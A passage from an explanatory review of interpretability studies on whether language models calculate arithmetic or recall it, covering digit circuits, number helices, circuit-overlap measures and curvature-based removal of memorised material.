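A circle is a natural way to represent something that repeats. Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed that language models add using Fourier features, meaning components of a number's representation that repeat at regular intervals. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) proposed that models represent numbers on a generalised helix. In general form, such a representation of a number *n* is

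$$\text{helix}(n) = C\left[\,n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \ldots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T_k}\right]^{\top}$$

The first coordinate increases linearly with the number. Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a circle, and this position completes one turn each time the number increases by *T*. With one circle, the points form a helix. The matrix *C* maps these coordinates into the residual stream.

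On a circle with a period of 10, all numbers that end in 6 share a position. Adding two numbers then corresponds to adding their angles and discarding any complete turns:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, without complete turns | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The first circle is useful even though the second gives the whole answer, because the second is more easily misread. Neighbouring numbers on the second circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of about 11 degrees would turn 95 into 92. Neighbouring digits on the first are 36 degrees apart, so the same error would still leave 5 as the nearest digit. A long period is good for estimating size, and a short one is good for determining the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude also splits the calculation this way.

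Adding two numbers' vectors does not add their angles. To find the new position on a circle, a model would need something equivalent to the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum of two angles involve products, whereas the model's components only add their outputs to the residual stream. An MLP could approximate the products, because its neurons respond nonlinearly to their inputs. Kantamneni and Tegmark call their proposed method the "Clock" algorithm because it works like moving a hand around a dial.

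If a model added numbers this way, it would be the clearest case of computation among these accounts. The same two identities work for every pair of numbers, so the model wouldn't need to store that 6 + 9 is 15. But finding the circles doesn't show how the model uses them, because it could also place numbers on circles and then use a lookup table. For example, a neuron could respond to the positions for 6 and 9 and promote answers ending in 5.

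Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter, but argue that many heuristics use these features as part of a more complicated mechanism. They also point out that Zhou and colleagues studied models with extra training on arithmetic, and such models may add differently from those with ordinary training.

### A circuit for each digit

In column addition, people add the units, tens and hundreds separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for a similar division among a model's neurons. They worked mostly with Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, which can output a three-digit number as one token, so the output format doesn't require them to treat the digits separately.

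To find neurons for the units place, researchers looked for those that responded similarly to problems with the same units sum and differently to problems with a different one. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 both require adding 7 + 1 in the units place. They did the same for the tens and hundreds. All the problems used three-digit numbers and required no carrying.

They then tested each group by copying its activity from one problem to another. On 347 + 231, the answer is 578. If the units neurons take their values from 261 + 512, whose answer is 773, the model should now give 573, with only the last digit changed. The table shows how often this kind of replacement changed the model's answer to exactly the predicted one, for additions in which the second number differed between the two problems:

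| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The model often failed to give the predicted answer, but the probability of that answer rose in every case, usually by much more than the probability of any other mixture of digits. Replacing the hundreds neurons in Llama 3 8B raised the probability of the predicted answer from 0.23 to 45.79 per cent. The units digit was less cleanly separated from the others. The predicted answer gained 31 percentage points, but an answer in which the tens digit also changed gained 11.

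In Llama 3 8B, on average about 60 per cent of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of these circuits, compared with the 1.5 per cent that Nikankin and colleagues needed. The two groups selected neurons by different criteria. The method used in *Modular Arithmetic* would include a neuron that responds reliably to the units digits even if it has little effect on the answer.

The main experiment excludes problems that require carrying, such as 36 + 59. In a further test, Baeumel and colleagues took a problem whose answer was 578 and replaced the values of its units neurons with those from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 is 12. If these neurons also controlled the carry, the answer should have changed to 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, which suggests that some other mechanism handles carrying.

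*The Shape of Addition (2026)* offers a little evidence about when the calculation might happen. In Qwen3-4B, probes could read the sum of the digits at a given place from layer 24 onwards, but did little better than chance at earlier layers. Information about the carry settled at the same layer. This fits the idea that the model works out both at once and then combines them, but probes can't show that later layers use either.

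How a model splits numbers into tokens also affects which circuits it needs. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. On three-digit problems, once information about the numbers had reached the last token, 70 to 90 per cent of the neurons in each later layer were sensitive to the hundreds digits, and none belonged to a units circuit. The model doesn't need the units until it has written the first two digits, so a researcher who looked only at the first output token would miss part of the calculation.

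Separate digit circuits also mix lookup and computation. Splitting 347 + 231 into three smaller sums is computation, and it works for combinations of digits the model may never have seen together. But the experiments don't show whether the units circuit calculates 7 + 1 or looks up 8 in a table.

### Fixing the answer after layer 17

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) studied what happens once the numbers have reached the last token. It again used Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, and tested addition problems with three-digit results.

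Yan first replaced residual stream vectors in one problem with those from a second problem. At any layer up to the 16th, replacing the vectors at all tokens before the last made the model give the second problem's answer about 99 per cent of the time, while replacing only the last token's vector never did. From layer 17 onwards, the last token's vector alone determined the answer.

Switching off attention had a similarly abrupt effect. Accuracy fell to around zero when attention was off from layer 17 to the end, but stayed above 99.9 per cent when it was off only from layer 18. (Yan gives the boundary as layer 16 in some places and 17 in others.) One of the heads that Nikankin and colleagues found copying a number to the last token is in the model's 17th layer, which they call layer 16 because they count from zero. Routing therefore ends at about the same layer in both studies. After that,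 the MLPs do almost all the remaining computation, using a single vector.

Yan then tried to edit the answer in that vector. To change 423 into 453, one can calculate a direction for a tens digit of 2 and another for a tens digit of 5, using the difference between average vectors, and replace the last token's vector **h** with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \beta\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{2} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{u}}_{5}$$

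where α and β set the strength of the change. This worked well if both directions came from problems whose answers also had 4 in the hundreds place. Directions from problems with a different hundreds digit mostly failed.

The set of directions for the tens digits seemed to rotate when the hundreds digit changed, roughly keeping its arrangement. When Yan estimated this rotation and applied it to the directions before using them, most of the edits worked again. Random rotations and rotations for the wrong hundreds digit did not help. A similar relationship held between the units and tens digits.

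Each digit can be changed without changing the others, but the digits are not fully independent, because the way the model represents each one depends on its neighbour. A direction found on one set of problems can therefore fail on another even though the model still represents the relevant property, because the property now lies along a different direction.

### Symbols, words and code

A model might learn "36 + 59 =" as a familiar string of text without connecting it to the same sum in a word problem. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested this by giving three Llama models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. Performance varied considerably with the form. Llama 3 8B solved 96.9 per cent of 2,520 multiplications as code, 75.4 per cent as symbols and 65.3 per cent as word problems.

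For each form, the researchers ranked neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, using only problems that the model solved. The three rankings were most similar for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. Ablating the shared neurons sharply reduced circuit faithfulness in every form, whereas ablating an equal number of random neurons had little effect. For addition and subtraction, the neurons common to all three top-ranked lists restored nearly all of the model's performance once each list contained between 100 and 500 neurons per layer. This test left attention and the earlier layers intact, so the shared neurons weren't doing the whole task.

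The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one form but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activity of roughly 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97 per cent of failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of failed multiplications, while copying that of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

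Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in one shared circuit, rather than from separate circuits. The first part of this conclusion is well supported, but the transfer doesn't explain what went wrong. These neurons help write the answer, and their activity in a successful run already reflects the correct answer, so copying it could hide an earlier fault, such as failing to pick out the right numbers from a story.

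The neurons' roles also varied more than the term "form-invariant" suggests. The researchers sorted the neurons into the heuristic types described by Nikankin and colleagues, and on average only 30.6 per cent had exactly the same set of types in all three forms. Partial agreement between two forms was much higher, as the types a neuron had in both made up 75 per cent of those it had in either.

This is good evidence against the simplest kind of lookup, in which the model completes a memorised string, because a word problem shares little text with an equation. But the model could still be using a table of stored answers whatever the wording, just as a person who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 can use that fact in an equation or a story.

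### Do harder sums go beyond recall?

Small sums appear more often in text than large ones, so a model might retrieve the answers to small sums and calculate the large ones. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) suggest something like this in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*. They studied the 44-layer model GPT-NeoX-20B by converting the residual stream at the last token into vocabulary scores after each attention and MLP step. They compared problems with numbers no larger than 99 to problems with numbers up to 520.

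The model's predictions began to shift towards numbers in general at around layer 9, long before they shifted towards the right one. For small additions, the correct answer emerged as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction at around layers 32 to 34. For larger ones, it emerged between layers 35 and 40 and rose sharply in the last layer. The researchers say this could indicate different mechanisms for easy and hard problems.

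The difference in timing has other possible explanations. The averages included problems the model got wrong, and it solved 97 per cent of the small additions but only 79 per cent of the large ones. Even on the problems it solved, a single mechanism might take longer to separate the correct answer from other candidates when there are more candidates. Factual answers also reach the last token in the later layers, so a late answer isn't in itself a sign of calculation.

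The same study also shows that information can be present before this method detects it. The plus sign appeared among the model's top predictions at layer 37, but when the researchers replaced the attention output at layer 14 with the output from the corresponding subtraction, the probability of the correct sum fell by more than 30 percentage points. Information about the operator had evidently arrived more than 20 layers before it appeared in the vocabulary scores.

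Baeumel and colleagues also argue that the model treats addition like a function. After attention steps, the first number became the top prediction at some layer in 49 per cent of problems and the second in 45 per cent, but in 64 per cent of cases only one of the two did. They suggest that one number serves as the argument while the model gradually transforms the other into the result. They may be right, but a number can be present in the vector without being the top prediction. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues found a separate head for copying each number.

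The number of possible problems is a better reason to doubt pure recall. About 136,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum of 520 or less. Storing each one separately would be wasteful, though perhaps not impossible for a model with 20 billion parameters. However, a large model doesn't necessarily learn a method for adding. GPT-2 XL, in which Meng and colleagues traced factual recall, solved only 8 per cent of the small additions and none of the large ones, so a model can evidently retrieve many facts without being able to add.

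### Rival accounts or different levels?

Some of these accounts are compatible because they describe the model at different scales. A helix describes how the residual stream represents a number, a heuristic describes what one neuron does with that representation, and a digit circuit describes what many neurons do together. For example, a neuron that promotes results from 900 to 999 also promotes a 9 in the hundreds place. In their 2025 study, Baeumel and colleagues examined the most sensitive neurons in their digit circuits and found such a neuron in the hundreds circuit and one that responded to even results in the units circuit. They suggest that heuristics may be fragments of digit circuits, but they examined only a small selection of neurons and describe the analysis as preliminary.

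The accounts conflict more clearly over how the model combines its partial results. In the account of Claude, one path estimates the size of the whole sum, while in the digit-circuit account, separate circuits handle the tens and hundreds. The models could work differently, or one broad estimate could look like separate tens and hundreds circuits when the test problems involve no carrying. Adding angles and looking up 6 + 9 are also different ways of finding the last digit, even if both start from the same circle. No experiment described here directly compares these two methods in one model.

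These experiments also don't separate sums that appeared in a model's training text from sums that didn't. A bag of heuristics could handle both, since rules about ranges and last digits also apply to new pairs of numbers. This reuse is the main difference between storing arithmetic and storing a fact such as the capital of France. A stored entry for 6 + 9 helps with every pair of numbers that end in those digits, but knowing that France's capital is Paris doesn't help a model name the capital of Peru. These models still rely heavily on memory to calculate, but they mostly store reusable parts of answers.

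## Do the parts used for facts and for arithmetic overlap?

Studies of fact retrieval implicate early MLPs at the subject's name, while studies of addition implicate late MLPs at the last token. Most of these studies used different models, prompts and measures, so the contrast could come partly from these differences. A fair comparison applies one method to both tasks in the same model.

*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) made this comparison in GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. The arithmetic prompts were pairs of questions with the same operator but different numbers, such as "What is the product of 11 and 17?" The factual prompts followed templates such as "Paris is the capital of", and each pair differed only in the subject. Stolfo and colleagues patched the output of one MLP or attention layer at a time,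 at one token, and measured the effect with the same *E* that Nikankin and colleagues later used.

To compare tasks, the researchers calculated how much of the total effect came from late MLPs, meaning those in the second half of the model, acting at the last token:

$$\text{late share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{late}} \log(1 + E_i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{all}} \log(1 + E_i)}$$

| Task (GPT-J) | Late share |
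|---|---|
| Arithmetic with numerals | 40.2% |
| Arithmetic with number words | 27.8% |
| Arithmetic, both questions having the same answer | 4.4% |
| Finding a number in the prompt | 8.7% |
| Facts | 4.2% |

For facts, the largest effects came from early MLPs at the subject's tokens, as Meng and colleagues had found. The late MLPs mattered about ten times as much for arithmetic as for facts.

The other rows suggest that the late MLPs write the result. When the two questions had the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, swapping the late MLPs' outputs made little difference. If those outputs merely passed on the numbers in the question, they would still have differed. In the number-finding task, the model read that Paul had certain quantities of two things and had to say how many he had of one of them. The late share was low there too, so these MLPs are not simply the part of the model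 that outputs numbers.

The late MLPs also became more important as a model learned to calculate. Pythia 2.8B initially did poorly on questions with three numbers, and the late MLPs' share was 13.5 per cent. After Stolfo and colleagues trained it on a small set of such questions, it got about 40 per cent of them right and the share rose to 24.7 per cent.

The split between early MLPs for facts and late MLPs for arithmetic is only partial. The first MLP had a large effect at the number tokens in arithmetic, just as early MLPs did at the subject tokens in factual prompts. The main difference is that arithmetic also depends on a later group of MLPs. The method may underestimate how much that later group contributes to factual retrieval. Chughtai and colleagues found MLPs at the last token that promote a whole category of answers without favouring the right one. An MLP that promotes countries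 in general would have much the same output for "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of", so swapping its output between the two runs would have little effect.

### The 400 most influential neurons

Two tasks can use the same layer but different neurons within it. Stolfo and colleagues therefore examined layer 19, the late layer with the largest effect on every task. They patched its 4,096 neurons one at a time, ranked them by their effect on each task, and compared the top 400. They used "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that the MLP writes to the residual stream, unlike the key-and-value neurons that Geva and colleagues describe.

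Arithmetic with numerals and arithmetic with number words shared 50 per cent of their top 400 neurons. Arithmetic and number-finding shared 22 to 23 per cent, and arithmetic and facts shared 9 to 10 per cent. Two random lists of 400 would share about 39 neurons on average (400 × 400 / 4,096), or 9.8 per cent. Knowing that a neuron in this layer matters for arithmetic therefore does not help predict whether it matters for facts.

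This is weaker evidence for separate neurons than it looks, because late MLPs at the last token contributed very little to factual answers. The ranking of neurons for facts at layer 19 may therefore be mostly noise, and a noisy ranking overlaps with any other at about the chance rate. The result shows that the neurons GPT-J uses to write sums are not a general store of answers, but it reveals much less about the neurons GPT-J uses to retrieve facts, most of which are probably in earlier layers. Stolfo and colleagues also point out that counting shared neurons ignores the size of their effects.

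The neuron test used only numbers from 1 to 20. A model is more likely to have memorised 6 + 9 than 136 + 159, so it may have recalled some of these answers instead of calculating them. If so, it still didn't produce them with the neurons that ranked highest for facts.

### Two ways to compare circuits

Later studies compared whole circuits, using two measures of similarity. The simpler one, intersection over union (IoU), is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If $E_A$ and $E_B$ are the sets of edges in the circuits for tasks *A* and *B*, then

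$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{|E_A \cap E_B|}{|E_A \cup E_B|}$$

Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no common edges score 0. The score that two unrelated circuits would get by chance depends on their size. Suppose a model has a million edges, and two circuits each contain 2.5 per cent of them, chosen at random. Each has 25,000 edges, and on average 2.5 per cent of the first circuit's edges, or 625, will also be in the second. Between them they contain 49,375 different edges, so the expected IoU is about 625 / 49,375, or 1.3 per cent. For circuits that each contain a fraction *p* of the edges, the general formula is

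$$\text{expected IoU} \approx \frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than the overlap that Stolfo and colleagues reported, which divides the number of shared neurons by the length of one list. Two lists of 400 neurons with 200 in common have an overlap of 50 per cent on their measure but an IoU of 33 per cent.

The second measure, cross-task faithfulness, is the circuit faithfulness of one task's circuit on another task. If $m_{A \leftarrow B}$ is the gap between the right and the wrong answer when the model runs on task *A* with only task *B*'s circuit intact, the score for one pair of prompts is

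$$F(A \leftarrow B) = \frac{m_{A \leftarrow B} - m_{\text{altered}}}{m_{\text{original}} - m_{\text{altered}}}$$

The researcher transfers only the list of edges, so no information about task *B*'s prompts enters the model.

The wrong answer can still have the higher logit when the score is moderate. Suppose the right answer's logit minus the wrong answer's is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the altered one. A score of 0.3 then corresponds to a difference of −4 + 0.3 × 8, or −1.6, so the wrong answer's logit is still higher. The right answer's logit is higher only if the score is above 0.5.

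Both measures require a circuit for each task. A large model has too many edges to test them all individually, so the studies below estimated each edge's importance with a method called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov introduced it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). The score for an edge from component *i* to component *j* is

$$s_{i \to j} = (\mathbf{h}_i - \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_j}\, m\!\left(\tilde{\mathbf{x}} + \tfrac{k}{T}(\mathbf{x} - \tilde{\mathbf{x}})\right)$$

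The first factor is how much *i*'s output differs between the original prompt **x** and the altered prompt **x̃**. The second is how sensitive the gap *m* is to *j*'s input, averaged over *T* blends of the two prompts. The researchers then keep the edges whose scores are furthest from zero. The method ranks edges better than it measures the size of their effects.

### Capitals, years and sums

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison of circuits for facts and arithmetic. The researchers studied whether models separate grammar from the use of language to reason and recall. They compared circuits for ten main tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 500 examples per task. Each circuit was the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reached a faithfulness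 of 0.85.

Three of their tasks are relevant here:

- **Country–capital.** The model continues "France, whose capital," with "Paris". The altered prompt names another country, such as Italy.
- **Greater-than.** The model continues "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a number above 42. The altered prompt gives a year ending in 01.
- **Arithmetic.** The model completes sums such as "25 + 3 =". The altered prompt has the same operator and different numbers. This was an extra task, tested only in Llama 3 8B because the models split numbers into tokens differently.

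Circuit overlap was low for almost all pairs of tasks, with a median IoU of 0.11. The arithmetic circuit did not have especially high overlap with any other circuit, including those for the country–capital and greater-than tasks, even though the greater-than task also requires working with numbers.

That second result makes the first harder to interpret. If models had one set of components for facts and another for calculation, two numerical tasks should share more components with each other than either shares with naming capitals. The low overlap between facts and arithmetic may therefore reflect a general tendency for different tasks to have different circuits. The most similar pair was the country–capital task and its reverse, naming the country from the capital, with an IoU of only 0.43. Both tasks use the same facts, so 0.43 may be close to the highest score we could expect from two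 differently worded tasks.

The overlap was also well above chance. The circuits contained between 0.71 and 3.00 per cent of a model's edges on average, and two random circuits at the upper end of that range would have an IoU of about 0.015. Random circuits are a weak baseline, however, because a working circuit has to connect the prompt to the answer, and many tasks may use the same edges to do that. Differences in circuit size also limit the IoU, which would be only 0.24 even if the smallest circuit lay entirely within the largest.

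Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit contained every MLP. Most of the edges that all the circuits shared connected MLPs to each other, and they spanned the whole depth of the model. Removing this "MLP backbone" cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. Facts and arithmetic therefore share whole components. They differ mostly in which connections matter and, as Stolfo and colleagues found, in which tokens the MLPs act on.

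When the researchers grouped tasks by cross-task faithfulness, meaning which tasks' circuits could support which other tasks, the two capital tasks formed their own group, separate from greater-than. But when they grouped tasks by how much of one circuit another contained, the capital tasks fell loosely into the same group as greater-than and several grammar tasks. They reported only IoU for the arithmetic task, so this study doesn't show whether a circuit for naming capitals could support addition.

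Results from the same tests on whole components and on neurons are harder to compare with these figures. The component circuits contained about a quarter of each model on average. Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.14 (0.25 / 1.75), so a score of 0.11 would be well above chance for edges but slightly below it for components. Claims of "low overlap" can therefore be compared across studies only if they include the size of the circuits and the type of unit used.

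### Arithmetic and knowledge of words

Kisako and colleagues looked more closely at arithmetic, using ten tasks, five models and 500 pairs of prompts per task. The arithmetic problems had three terms, such as 2 × 12 + 3. The researchers also wrote the same problems in words and asked the models to convert expressions from symbols to words without calculating anything. For the main comparison, they kept the top 2.5 per cent of edges for each task.

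The circuits for arithmetic problems written in numerals and in words were largely interchangeable. In Qwen3-8B, the numeral circuit scored 0.53 on the word versions, compared with 0.57 for the circuit found on those versions. But the numeral circuit scored only −0.01 on making verbs agree with their subjects and 0.01 on choosing "he" or "she". Kisako and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and linguistic circuits are largely separate. The broad division remained in Qwen3-8B whether they kept the top 5 per cent of edges or used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

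None of the ten tasks tests fact retrieval in the ordinary sense. The nearest is hypernym judgment, in which the model continues "roses, and other" with "flower". A model can know that roses are flowers only from training, but Kisako and colleagues treat this as knowledge of language, and it may work differently from knowing a capital city. The faithfulness scores for hypernyms and arithmetic are nevertheless informative because they differ so much by direction:

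| Model | Own circuit on arithmetic | Hypernym circuit on arithmetic | Own circuit on hypernyms | Arithmetic circuit on hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.94 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the hypernym circuit achieved more than half the score of the arithmetic circuit on arithmetic. In the other direction, the arithmetic circuit achieved only 6 per cent of the hypernym circuit's score on hypernyms. IoU would hide this difference because it gives the same number in both directions. (The result for Qwen3-1.7B is less reliable, since the model got only 29.6 per cent of the hypernyms right.)

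Much of the transfer from the hypernym circuit to arithmetic probably comes from components that many tasks need, rather than from any that retrieve stored knowledge. The circuit for subject–verb agreement also scored 0.23 on arithmetic in the same model, compared with the hypernym circuit's 0.34. In Qwen3-8B the two scores were closer, at 0.24 and 0.29.

The conversion task supports this interpretation. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for turning an expression into words scored 0.48 on arithmetic, 80 per cent of the arithmetic circuit's score. The conversion requires no calculation, but both tasks require reading the numbers, which could account for some of the transfer. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the fixed size of the circuits also contributes. Each circuit contains the top 2.5 per cent of edges, so if an easy task needs fewer, its circuit includes extra edges that may help with other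 tasks. Transfer fell when the researchers let the size vary with the task.

Their scores also depend on only the first token of each answer. Gemma 2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so its arithmetic circuit for a two-digit answer covers the choice of the first digit and perhaps little else. In Qwen3-8B, the researchers also scored the complete answers for four of the tasks that can have longer answers, and the results for arithmetic in words changed little. They left arithmetic in numerals out of this check and reused the circuits found from first tokens.

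### Recall and reasoning questions

Circuit overlap is indirect evidence, because it doesn't show whether damaging one task's circuit would spare the other task. In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim to have found a double dissociation, in which damage to either circuit spares the other task. According to the abstract, disabling "recall circuits" lowered factual accuracy by up to 15 per cent and left reasoning intact, while disabling "reasoning circuits" lowered reasoning accuracy by a similar amount.

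The rest of the 2025 version doesn't support so strong a claim. The abstract refers to two families of models, but according to the limitations section, all the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and technical constraints limited the ablation of attention heads. The conclusion describes validation by ablation as inconclusive. The test set had 30 questions of each type, so a 15 per cent difference would be four or five questions.

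The detailed results in this version are about activity instead. Fartale and colleagues recorded the model's internal values at the last token of each prompt and compared them between the two types of question. They classified 15 of the 28 layers as specialised for recall, three as specialised for reasoning and ten as mixed. They also classified 583 of 784 attention heads as specialised, and found that 30.74 per cent of the neurons responded differently to the two types. The reasoning layers were 1, 2 and 18, which doesn't fit the paper's suggestion elsewhere that deeper layers do more of the reasoning.

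The prompts provide a simpler explanation for many of these differences. One recall question was "What is the capital of France?" One reasoning question stated that Paris is France's capital and that France lies in Europe, then asked which continent Paris was in. Reasoning questions were much longer, began with "If" and stated the information needed to answer them. All the questions of each type came from fixed templates, so a neuron that responded to any of these features would look specialised for reasoning. For specialised heads, the two types of question differed by 6.83 standard deviations on average, so the two sets of values hardly overlapped, as one would expect if the heads were distinguishing two templates.

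The study also has limited relevance to arithmetic. The abstract describes the test material as linguistic puzzles, while the dataset section contains geography questions. Neither involves sums. The model could also have answered the reasoning question from memory, since it has very probably learned that Paris is in Europe.

### Does low overlap mean separate mechanisms?

Suppose two circuits have 1,000 edges each and share 100. Their IoU is only 5 per cent, but if those 100 edges account for most of the performance on both tasks, each circuit may support the other task quite well. Two circuits that share 900 edges have an IoU of 82 per cent, yet one will fail at the other's task if it lacks the edge that carries the second number to the last token. Kisako and colleagues think that something like the first case may explain why some tasks in their study transferred better than their IoU would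 suggest, and they caution that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean independent mechanisms. Hanna and colleagues also regard cross-task faithfulness as an important measure of similarity, because it gives more weight to the most important edges.

Neither measure records the token position at which an edge matters, because the graphs in both studies have one node for each MLP, regardless of the token. An MLP used for facts at "France" and for sums at "=" would be the same node in both circuits, perhaps with the same edges. A comparison of circuits could therefore fail to show the separation that Stolfo and colleagues found between the subject's tokens and the last token, so their result isn't contradicted by the fact that every circuit includes every MLP.

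Patching also misses components that respond to what the two prompts in a pair share. In Hanna and colleagues' study, both factual prompts asked for a capital and both sums had the same operator, so the circuits could leave out components that respond to the word "capital" or the plus sign. Kisako and colleagues let the operators differ, so their arithmetic circuits can include components that the other study would miss. Pairs of prompts from a single task are also a poor way to find any components that determine whether the model retrieves an answer or calculates one.

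Other choices in an ablation also affect the results. In *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders identify six ways in which such experiments often differ, and show that faithfulness scores for three published circuits were highly sensitive to these details. Using a more precise method, they found that two of the circuits were much less faithful than their discoverers had reported. None of the three was a circuit for both facts and arithmetic, but both circuit comparisons above rely on faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold other than 0.85 could change their results.

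A circuit found from 500 pairs of prompts might also differ from one found from another 500. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, argue for treating circuit discovery as a statistical procedure and analyse the variance of EAP-IG. The comparison between facts and arithmetic needs this kind of analysis. If two circuits for naming capitals, found from different samples, had an IoU of 0.9, then an IoU of 0.11 between the capitals and sums circuits would suggest a large difference between the tasks. If the two capitals circuits had an IoU of only 0.3, a good part of the apparent difference between the tasks could come from the procedure.

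Prompt format is perhaps the hardest of these problems to avoid. "France, whose capital," is a phrase answered by a name, whereas "25 + 3 =" is a string of symbols answered by a number. The two prompts could require different connections even if a model retrieved both answers from memory. Stolfo and colleagues partly controlled for the type of answer with their number-finding task, and Kisako and colleagues controlled for symbols by writing sums in words. But the number-finding task included the answer in the prompt, so the model didn't have to retrieve it from its weights.

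A better control would be a fact with a numerical answer. For example, an experimenter could compare "The number of keys on a piano is" with "The sum of 51 and 37 is", both of which have the answer 88. If the late MLPs had a large effect on both, the division that Stolfo and colleagues found would be better explained by the need to produce a number that isn't in the prompt than by calculation. If they had a large effect only on the sum, the case for a separate calculation mechanism would be much stronger.

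## What is lost when memorised material is removed from the weights?

Removing or switching off part of a model and recording what it can still do tests for separate mechanisms more directly than comparing circuits does. Three groups have done this. One of them, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) at the interpretability company Goodfire, wanted to stop a model from reciting its training text. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they removed the parts of the weights that seemed to serve mainly for recitation, then tested the model on facts, arithmetic and logic.

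If models recall facts but calculate sums, removing memorised material from the weights should damage factual recall and spare arithmetic. In the experiment, arithmetic performance fell at least as much as factual recall, while logical reasoning barely declined.

### Sharp for one passage, flat on average

A model's loss measures how badly it predicts a text. Curvature measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. If training has brought the model close to a minimum, a small change **δ** to the weights raises the loss by about

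$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top} H\,\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

where *H*, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Some changes raise the loss steeply and others barely affect it. The directions here are patterns of change across many weights, unlike the directions in the residual stream that researchers use for steering.

Earlier studies found that the loss on a single memorised passage is sharply curved, because a slight change to the relevant weights stops the model from reproducing it. Merullo and colleagues instead averaged the curvature over many passages, which makes a weight direction that matters for only one passage look flatter than a direction that matters for many. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 500 on one passage in 1,000 and 0 on the rest. Its average curvature is 0.5. A second direction, with a curvature of 5 on every passage,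 has an average of 5, which is ten times higher.

A flat direction is therefore one that few passages in the sample depend on, and it does not necessarily hold memorised text. Goodfire's explainer, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, associates low curvature with memorised content "and other rarely-used patterns", and arithmetic could plausibly belong to either group.

### Ranking the components of a weight matrix

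Nobody can compute the full Hessian of a large model. A single weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns has 16 million weights, so its part of the Hessian would have 256 trillion entries. The researchers used an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015 to speed up training. It needs only two averages for each matrix *W*:

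$$A = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}\mathbf{a}^{\top}], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^{\top}], \qquad F_W \approx G \otimes A$$

Here **a** is the matrix's input vector, and **g** is the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the matrix's output changed. The Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of *G* by the whole of *A*. The result approximates the Fisher information matrix, which is used in place of the Hessian. This approximation assumes that the inputs and the gradients vary independently. In the example above, *A* and *G* have only 16 million entries each.

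The next step splits *W* into components. Each component pairs an eigenvector **v**ⱼ of *A* with an eigenvector **u**ᵢ of *G*, so it reads its input along one line and writes its output along another:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_j^{\top}, \qquad C_{ij} = \mathbf{u}_i^{\top} W \mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \text{curvature}_{ij} = \lambda_i\,\mu_j$$

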